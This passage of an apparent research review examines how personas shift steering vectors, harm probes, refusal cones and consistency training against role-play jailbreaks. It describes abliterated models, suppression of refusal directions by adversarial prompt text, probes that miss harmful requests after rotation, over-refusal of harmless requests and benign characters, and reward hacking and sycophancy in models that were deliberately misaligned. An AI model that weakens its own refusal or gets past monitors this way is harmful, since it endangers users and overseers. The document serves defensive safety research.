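Steerability is again a slope against steering strength, here for the share of outputs that express the concept, per unit of the vector's length. Their formula is

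steerability ∝ ‖v_d‖^(m+n) · sin^m θ · cos^n θ

Here v_d is the sample's axis, θ is the angle between the steering vector and the axis, and m and n are positive constants shared by all samples. If m and n are both 1, the part that depends on the angle is 0 at 0 degrees, 0.43 at 30, 0.5 at 45 and 0 again at 90. So the formula predicts that a vector pointing exactly along the axis has no effect, which conflicts with the paper's claim that a push along the axis is enough to produce the concept in the ideal case. The formula may still fit vectors at intermediate angles, but it can't hold near 0 degrees.

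The paper also argues that the axis and the steering vector aren't enough to predict which sector is favourable. Its proof allows the other concepts' combined contribution in the plane to be larger or smaller than the target's, but the two must be equal and opposite because the perpendicular parts have to cancel. The favourable side is therefore always the one that the target's own perpendicular part points towards. If each concept has a fixed direction, someone who knew the target's direction could work out that side from the axis, provided the target contributes positively. The uncertainty would come from not knowing the concept's true direction, which is a practical and perhaps solvable problem.

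### Evidence for the cylinder

The main experiments used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 100 AxBench concepts and ordinary instructions. To map the space around a sample, Gao and colleagues optimised steering vectors of different lengths to produce a target sentence. The vectors' main direction of variation gave the axis, and the next two gave the plane. The loss rose or fell depending on the direction of movement within the plane, and the good and bad regions stayed in similar places as steering along the axis became stronger.

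Those stable regions support the idea that perpendicular components matter. The axis is weaker evidence, because each optimisation started from a scaled copy of the measured difference between two prompts and ran for only 30 steps. The vectors would therefore have varied mainly along that difference even if optimisation had barely changed them.

In a second experiment, the researchers shrank the part of an ordinary steering vector perpendicular to the sample's axis and left the rest unchanged. When they kept more of the perpendicular part, the concept appeared at lower steering strengths, but the text also broke down sooner. The perpendicular part therefore contributes to the effect, but the experiment doesn't show that it is especially effective for its length, because keeping it also makes the vector longer. If a vector is 60 degrees from the axis, removing the perpendicular part halves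 its length. Rescaling the vectors to equal length would separate the effect of direction from the effect of length.

For pairs of samples with the same target concept, similarity between the two axes didn't predict whether the concept appeared at similar steering strengths (correlation −0.034). An operator therefore can't tell how strongly to steer a sample from its axis alone. The result fits the claim that steering varies between samples, but noisy measurements or a different geometry could also produce it.

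A persona prompt changes the starting representation and could therefore change the axis. A steering vector computed earlier might land on the unfavourable side after only a small rotation. This would explain failures that don't show up in the cosine similarity, but the experiments didn't include persona prompts or role-play attacks. The hypothesis doesn't yet provide a steering method. The researchers computed each test sample's axis from a second prompt that asked for the concept, and used it only to analyse the results.

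### A curved path between personas

*PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) turns a geometric idea into a steering method. Its displacement depends on the persona at each end of a path and on how far along the path the model should be, but not on the user's message.

The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B about 2,000 persona descriptions, including 500 of literary characters. The models answered 40 questions as each persona. The researchers then subtracted the average activation for a neutral prompt from each persona's average activation, which gave one point per persona. The points vary in roughly 15 to 23 dimensions, far fewer than the thousands in an activation.

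The straight-line distance between two personas ignores where the other personas are. The curved, or geodesic, distance is the length of the shortest route that steps only between neighbouring personas. Suppose a paediatrician is at (0, 0), a trial lawyer at (6, 0) and a measured professional at (3, 4). The straight-line distance from paediatrician to lawyer is 6. If the paediatrician and lawyer aren't neighbours but both are neighbours of the professional, the route has two steps of length 5, so the curved distance is 10, or 1.67 times the straight-line distance. There may be no persona at (3, 0), the middle of the straight line.

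The full method also treats steps as shorter in directions where nearby personas vary a lot. If the variance is 1 horizontally and 4 vertically, each step has length √(3²/1 + 4²/4), or about 3.6, so the route has length 7.2 and the ratio is 1.2. The straight-line distance isn't adjusted this way, so the ratio can differ from 1 even in a flat space. Because the ratio depends on the local variance as well as the shape of the route, it isn't a pure measure of curvature.

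Adjusting for variance and following neighbours both seem useful. In one test, Xu and colleagues used distance to decide which of two personas behaved more like a third. In Llama, straight-line distance was right 62.1% of the time. Adjusting for variance alone raised this to 64.3%, following neighbours alone raised it to 65.8%, and the full method reached 68.2%.

### Who benefits from the curved path

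The method steers by smoothing the route, picking points along it and adding the corresponding vectors to the residual stream. Xu and colleagues tested 200 persona pairs with ten intermediate points each. Three people rated 100 of the resulting dialogues for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Dialogues | Straight line | Curved path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All rated dialogues | 3.41 | 3.82 |
| Pairs with high distance ratios | 3.18 | 3.91 |
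| Pairs with low distance ratios | 3.65 | 3.72 |

The gain was 0.73 points for pairs in the top quarter of distance ratios but only 0.07 for those in the bottom quarter. On the automatic measures, Xu and colleagues found clear benefits for pairs with a ratio above about 1.2, which make up roughly 60% of random pairs.

One example goes from a conflict-averse paediatrician to a combative lawyer, with a ratio of 1.73. Asked how to respond to public criticism, the persona halfway along the straight line welcomes and attacks the criticism in the same answer. The halfway persona on the curved path calmly acknowledges the valid points and proposes a follow-up meeting.

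Much of the benefit may come from passing through real personas rather than from smoothing the route. For the high-ratio pairs in Llama, the score for consistency between replies was 0.58 on the straight line, 0.67 on an unsmoothed route through neighbouring personas and 0.72 on the smooth curve. In Mistral, smoothing made no difference to this score, but in both models it made personality change more steadily along the route. An operator who wants a persona between two others could therefore first look for a suitable one in the collection.

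The curved path improves only the blends between the two ends. It doesn't help a model reach the target persona more reliably, because both methods use the same vector at each end. The test pairs also appear to come from the same collection the researchers used to build the map, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work for a new character. Averaging each persona into one point also hides any change during a conversation.

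Xu and colleagues didn't test refusal or role-play attacks. More natural behaviour could make an attack worse, because a coherent character might answer a harmful request completely, while incoherent text gives little usable help. Anyone using the method near a villain persona should measure harmful compliance at intermediate points as well as at the ends, since a path between two safe personas may pass through an unsafe one.

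## What should stay the same when the persona changes

Even a safety method that changes its direction with the context, such as one with context-dependent displacements, relies on something staying constant. Refitting a probe for every persona, for example, works only if there is a signal for the probe to detect under each one. The table lists five candidate invariants, which are properties that may stay the same across personas.

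| What stays the same | What it supports | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separability: under every persona, some direction separates harmful from harmless requests | Refitting a monitor for each persona | A persona under which even a refitted probe does little better than chance |
| Containment: one small subspace or cone contains the direction for every persona | Monitoring or editing the whole set at once | A new persona whose direction controls refusal but lies mostly outside the set |
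| Sameness: the model treats a harmful request as it would without the role | Consistency training | A new role that makes the trained model answer requests it otherwise refuses |
| Position: the model stays near its default persona | Capping | Serious harm from a model that stayed within the allowed range |
| Link: recognising harm leads to refusal as reliably as it does without the role | Training or repairing the link | A model that answers harmful requests although the link is as strong as before |

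Each row is a claim about every persona, so it can be refuted by one clear counterexample but not proved by any number of successes. In practice, an operator can only show that an invariant holds for a stated range of personas and within a stated tolerance.

### Detecting harm when the direction moves

A fixed probe needs one direction that works under every persona. Separability is weaker, because each persona can have its own direction. Both claims can use AUROC, this time comparing random harmful and harmless requests in context c:

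AUROC(w, c) = P(⟨w, h_harmful⟩ > ⟨w, h_harmless⟩)

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) measured how detectable harmful intent is in small models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families. Each model had base, instruction-tuned and "abliterated" versions, the last with weights that no longer write to the refusal direction. The study compared versions with different weights rather than personas of one model, so it shows that a direction can move while harm stays detectable, but not that a persona has this effect.

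Llorente-Saguer fitted each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. In three of the model families, the base and instruction-tuned directions were 17 to 39 degrees apart, and using the base direction on the instruction-tuned model lowered AUROC by at most 0.010. In Gemma-3-1B, the two directions were 73 degrees apart.

| Direction used on the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-1B | AUROC | Harmful requests detected with 1% false alarms |
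| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own | 0.979 | 75.1% |
| The base model's | 0.922 | 17.5% |

AUROC fell by only 0.057, but the old direction would catch 175 of 1,000 harmful requests instead of 751. Those figures assume the operator resets the alarm threshold for the new model. Keeping the old threshold could also change the false-alarm rate.

A small drop in AUROC can reduce detection this much because a strict threshold depends on the highest-scoring harmless requests. If the scores for harmful and harmless requests followed normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.979 would give a detection rate of about 71%, and 0.922 would give about 37%. The actual rate of 17.5% is even lower, so some harmless requests probably scored unusually high. A third of the harmless test requests came from a set designed to resemble harmful ones.

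Refitting solved the problem in Gemma-3, where each version's own direction had an AUROC above 0.969. It also needed few examples, since a difference in means stopped improving after about 50 of each kind. But an operator would need labelled requests under the new persona and would have to notice that the persona had changed.

A probe can also separate two data sets for reasons unrelated to harm. All the harmful requests in the training source ended with punctuation, but only 0.1% of the harmless ones did, so punctuation alone gave an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed this punctuation before fitting any directions. A test of separability under personas should control for such differences more thoroughly, for example by using the matched harmful and harmless requests that Chowdhury and colleagues wrote.

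The claim also has to specify a token position. In the instruction-tuned models, reading the last token instead of taking the maximum over the request's tokens rotated the direction by about 73 degrees on average. This matches the Gemma-3 figure only by coincidence, but it shows how easily a change of method could be mistaken for an effect of persona. Position also matters for role-play, because the contrast between harmful and harmless requests can be strong at the request and weak where the reply begins.

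Even perfect separability would not make a model refuse. Harm was as easy to detect in the abliterated models as in the instruction-tuned ones, with AUROC differences of at most 0.003. Separability therefore supports an external monitor that blocks replies, but an operator who wants the model itself to refuse needs a stronger invariant.

### Refusal cones and the cost of more dimensions

An operator could avoid refitting by finding a set of directions large enough to cover every persona. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such sets, though not across personas. They looked for a cone, which consists of all the combinations

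λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

where the b's are perpendicular vectors of length 1. In two dimensions, this is a quarter of the plane. The λ's can't be negative because −b₁ should weaken refusal if b₁ strengthens it.

Adding more of any direction in the cone should steadily raise the chance of refusal, and removing it should make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. The researchers started with random vectors and adjusted them by gradient descent to meet these conditions, testing both these vectors and random directions between them.

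They found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. But the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models.

Perpendicular directions can also interact. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction, a second direction perpendicular to it became weaker in later layers. They therefore searched for directions that could each be removed without changing the strength of the others. In Gemma 2 2B, removing at least four of these together suppressed refusal more effectively than removing the ordinary difference-in-means direction. Adversarial text added to a prompt could also suppress one of them, so an attacker may be able to weaken refusal without access to the activations.

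These results show that refusal has many directions in ordinary assistant contexts. Containment requires something else, namely that the same set covers the directions from other contexts. If v_c is the direction fitted in context c and P projects onto the subspace spanned by the b's, the share left outside is

‖v_c − Pv_c‖² / ‖v_c‖²

A share near 0 for personas not used to choose the subspace would support containment. Even then, v_c might lie outside the cone, because the subspace also contains −b₁. Fitting on several contexts is no guarantee either, as the reversal of the opposite-day factuality direction showed.

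Using more dimensions improves coverage but makes removal riskier. Suppose an activation is (3, 2, 1, 4). Removing the first entry deletes 9 of its 30 units of squared length, and removing the first three deletes 14. The deleted amount never shrinks as dimensions are added, and some of it may carry information the model needs for other tasks.

Removing even one refusal direction can worsen a model's other behaviour. Across seven models, removing the difference-in-means direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by an average of 5.6 points. The loss was 3.1 points when the removed directions had been optimised to leave harmless answers unchanged. Li and Kasneci's two-direction edit and Nadaf's persona projection also weakened the behaviour that steering or training was meant to produce.

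Monitoring several directions is much less risky than editing them, because reading an activation doesn't change it. The main risks are false alarms and overfitting. An operator might therefore monitor a large subspace but edit only a small part of it.

### Training the model to ignore a role

Consistency training changes the model's weights so that extra text in the prompt has less effect. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions. Bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT, works on the model's outputs. The original model answers a plain request, and training then teaches it to give that answer y when the request comes with a role or other misleading text:

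loss = −log π(y | role, request)

where π is the probability the model gives to the answer. Activation consistency training, or ACT, matches the activations instead:

loss = average of ‖h(role, request) − h₀(request)‖²

Here h₀ is the original model's activation on the plain request. The average covers every layer, but only the final tokens that the two prompts share, because matching more positions made training unstable. If the role-play text continues after the request, this shared ending may contain little more than the tokens that mark the start of the reply.

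Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on harmful requests that it refused when they were stated plainly but answered when role-play or other attack text was added. On the ClearHarm benchmark, BCT lowered the attack success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%. The average rate over two benchmarks was 5.7% after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. But the BCT model answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 88.3% for the ACT model. Neither model's training included extra examples to prevent false refusals.

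BCT and ACT don't keep the same thing constant. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT increased the distance between the activations with and without the misleading text, while ACT barely reduced the output loss. After BCT, a model might therefore give the right answer while its activations move further from those an operator used to train a probe.

Later work has extended both versions. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) also describes jailbreaks as failures of invariance and trains the model to respond to a jailbreak prompt with the refusal it would give to the direct request. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) applies ACT to models that reason step by step.

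For personas, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, give the most precise statement of what should stay the same. For every persona p and harmful request q,

P(safe reply | p, q) ≈ P(safe reply | q)

This leaves the persona free to change how the model phrases a safe reply. Their training objective is stricter. It penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probability distribution over the model's replies differs with and without the persona. If this divergence is D, the chance of a safe reply can differ by at most √(D/2), so a divergence of 0.02 allows a gap of at most 10 percentage points. An equal chance of a safe reply doesn't guarantee a low divergence, because a pirate's refusal and a plain refusal can be equally safe but use different words.

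The full objective adds two terms to the consistency penalty. One trains the model to prefer safe replies to harmful ones, and the other preserves ordinary answers. The researchers tested the trained model on personas that a different search method had produced.

| Model | Attack success before training | Without the consistency term | Full objective | False refusals before and after full training |
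| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1% | 9.9% | 5.4% | 5.4%, 9.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2% | 7.2% | 5.2% | 12.8%, 17.9% |

The preference and ordinary-answer terms account for about 92% of the improvement in each model, so these results are mainly evidence for safety training on persona prompts, although the consistency term nearly halved the remaining attack success rate in Qwen. Role-playing scores barely changed in either model. Average capability was almost unchanged in Llama but fell from 0.650 to 0.629 in Qwen, mostly because of one science benchmark.

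### When sameness goes too far

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when the training target is too broad. The researchers gave a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model up to 32 harmless biographical facts about a character without asking it to play that character. (The model is Gemma 3 in the main text but Gemma 2 in the appendix.) Before consistency training, the model usually adopted the identity anyway. The researchers trained it with facts about Hitler and tested it on 24 harmful and 20 benign characters. Besides BCT and ACT, they tried matching attention patterns and matching activations inside the MLP blocks, which process each token separately.

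| Training | Harmful characters adopted | Their alignment score | Benign characters adopted | Their alignment score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93% | 11 | 97% | 90 |
| BCT | 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| ACT | 39% | 69 | 49% | 96 |
| Attention patterns | 49% | 49 | 52% | 98 |
| MLP activations | 0% | 100 | 0% | 60 |

BCT stopped the model from adopting the persona of Hitler, but also those of Marie Curie and Mozart. Training on Gandhi instead of Hitler gave the same result, so the model had apparently learned not to adopt any character from biographical facts. That might suit an assistant with a narrow purpose, but it removes an ability that is useful to operators who offer role-play.

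The perfect BCT scores are also weaker evidence of generalisation than they seem. Of the 44 characters, 43 were new, but the four test questions were among the 19 used in training, so the model may have learned safe answers to them. MLP matching gave an alignment score of exactly 60 for every benign character, which could reflect a stock answer or a quirk of the judge.

Training for one kind of consistency can also make another worse. When Gautam and colleagues used BCT to train Gemma 3 27B to stay calm after repeated rejection, its jailbreak success rate rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest that the model had learned to stay engaged under pressure, even when it should have refused. With BCT aimed at jailbreaks, the rate was 51%, so Gemma did not show the large improvement seen in Gemini.

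Keeping behaviour the same across personas also preserves any bad behaviour the model shows without a persona. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency methods to 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and emergent misalignment, but each method made sycophancy worse more often than better. Several of the methods train on answers that the model selects or revises, which can reinforce a fault that the model shows consistently. Irpan and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only training examples where the model's plain answer was safe.

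A role can also make a model safer. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one jailbreak benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. Strict sameness would undo that gain. A one-sided condition fits the aim better:

P(harmful reply | p, q) ≤ P(harmful reply | q) + ε

where ε is the largest increase the operator will accept. The condition still needs a low starting rate, because a model that answers half of all harmful requests without a persona could meet it by answering half of them with one.

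### What a role should still change

A role is only useful if it changes something, and users deliberately ask for changes in style, in the knowledge the character expresses and in harmless preferences. A children's tutor should explain gravity differently from a physics professor. A character modelled on Charles Darwin should not know about DNA, and a model playing someone who loves jazz should choose jazz over golf as a topic.

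The role should not change whether the model gives real help with serious harm. A model playing a pirate can refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent and stay in character. Gemini avoided the harmful answer while staying in character more often after ACT than after BCT, which produced more direct refusals. A safety test that accepts only standard refusal wording would penalise the better role-play.

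The model's knowledge should also stay the same when the persona changes. The model can write false beliefs into the dialogue of a character such as Darwin, but it should still be able to use the facts when a user steps out of the story and asks about a medical emergency. A truth monitor should therefore keep tracking the facts, whatever the character believes.

It can be hard to decide which requests a model should treat the same way in every role. A role may have a legitimate purpose, such as training security staff, that makes a detailed answer appropriate. It is safest to start with requests that the operator would refuse in every role. Borderline requests need their own rules, because a model that answers them differently in different roles may be working as intended.

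### Weighing the candidates

The requirement that comes closest to what an operator wants is that the model's safety behaviour on harmful requests stay the same across personas, whichever activations produce the reply. But behavioural tests cover only the personas someone has tried. An internal property that stays the same across personas might give better reason to expect safety in an untested one, provided that property has a known effect on behaviour.

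Capping position on the Assistant Axis made persona attacks less successful, but that position doesn't distinguish an angel persona from a demon persona. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) takes a related approach during training, fine-tuning a safe role into the model's parameters to defend against jailbreaks. The model would still need to be able to play other harmless roles.

Preserving the link from recognition to refusal is a more selective aim, because a character could change its voice and tastes without weakening that link. The link is hard to measure because a model can still refuse when its contrast at the start of the reply is much weaker than usual. A better measure is how much a controlled increase in the recognition signal raises refusal, with and without the role.

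For now, operators have the most reason to combine a one-sided behavioural requirement with a monitor that can be refitted. The requirement limits what the model may do, and the monitor can catch some harmful requests that get past it. Containment would make the monitor easier to maintain, but showing that it holds requires evidence from personas that weren't used to choose the subspace.

### A test on held-out personas

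One experiment could compare all five candidates. It should use at least two open-weight model families and about 60 personas, with 20 for fitting, 20 for choosing settings and 20 for the final test. The test group should include kinds of character absent from the other two groups, such as fictional villains if those groups contain only professions. Some personas should come from a system prompt and others from a long conversation.

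The requests should be matched harmful and harmless pairs, again in separate groups for fitting, choosing settings and testing. For each test persona, the researchers would compare three directions:

- a fixed direction, fitted under the default persona
- a refitted direction, fitted under the test persona on requests outside the final test
- a random direction, made by mixing differences between activations on ordinary prompts.

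The last choice makes the control harder to beat than a purely random direction. All three directions should have the same token position, layer and length. The researchers should choose the steering strength on the second group of personas and then keep it fixed. They would use each direction as a monitor, then add it to the activations on every request, harmful or harmless, with an unedited run for comparison.

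| Result under a test persona | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| The fixed and refitted directions detect harm and restore refusal, but the random one doesn't | The original direction is stable enough to keep |
| Only the refitted direction works | Harm is still separable, but the direction has moved |
| The refitted direction detects harm but doesn't restore refusal | The link or the readout has changed |
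| The refitted direction doesn't detect harm | Separability fails at that token position |
| The random direction raises refusal as much as the others | The edit disrupts the model in general |

The researchers could use the same data to test containment by measuring how much of each refitted direction lies outside a subspace built from the 20 fitting personas. They could also record each reply's position on the Assistant Axis to see whether harmful answers occur inside the allowed range. To test sameness, they could repeat the unedited run on a copy of the model that has undergone consistency training.

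Harm and false refusal need separate scores. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with an assigned persona initially both answered more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones, and an overall refusal rate could hide both changes. Two automatic judges should rate whether replies to harmful requests give usable help, and people should check a sample. Capability tests should measure general knowledge, mathematics, coherence and how well the model plays a harmless role.

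Testing more personas improves the estimate of average harmful compliance more than testing extra requests for each one. If harmful compliance varies between personas with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average over 20 personas has a standard error of about 4.5 points, however many requests each persona receives. Measuring the monitor's false-alarm rate does require many harmless requests, though. With 100 requests, a 1% rate is a single false alarm, so 1,000 would be a more sensible minimum.

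The researchers should set the passing limits before the final run and apply them to the worst persona as well as the average. For example, a fixed direction might pass if harmful compliance under every test persona stays within 5 points of the default rate, false refusals rise by no more than 2 points, and no capability score falls by more than 2 points. If the refitted direction passes and the fixed one fails, the operator should refit the direction for each new persona. If both fail, the operator should not rely on steering to keep those personas safe.
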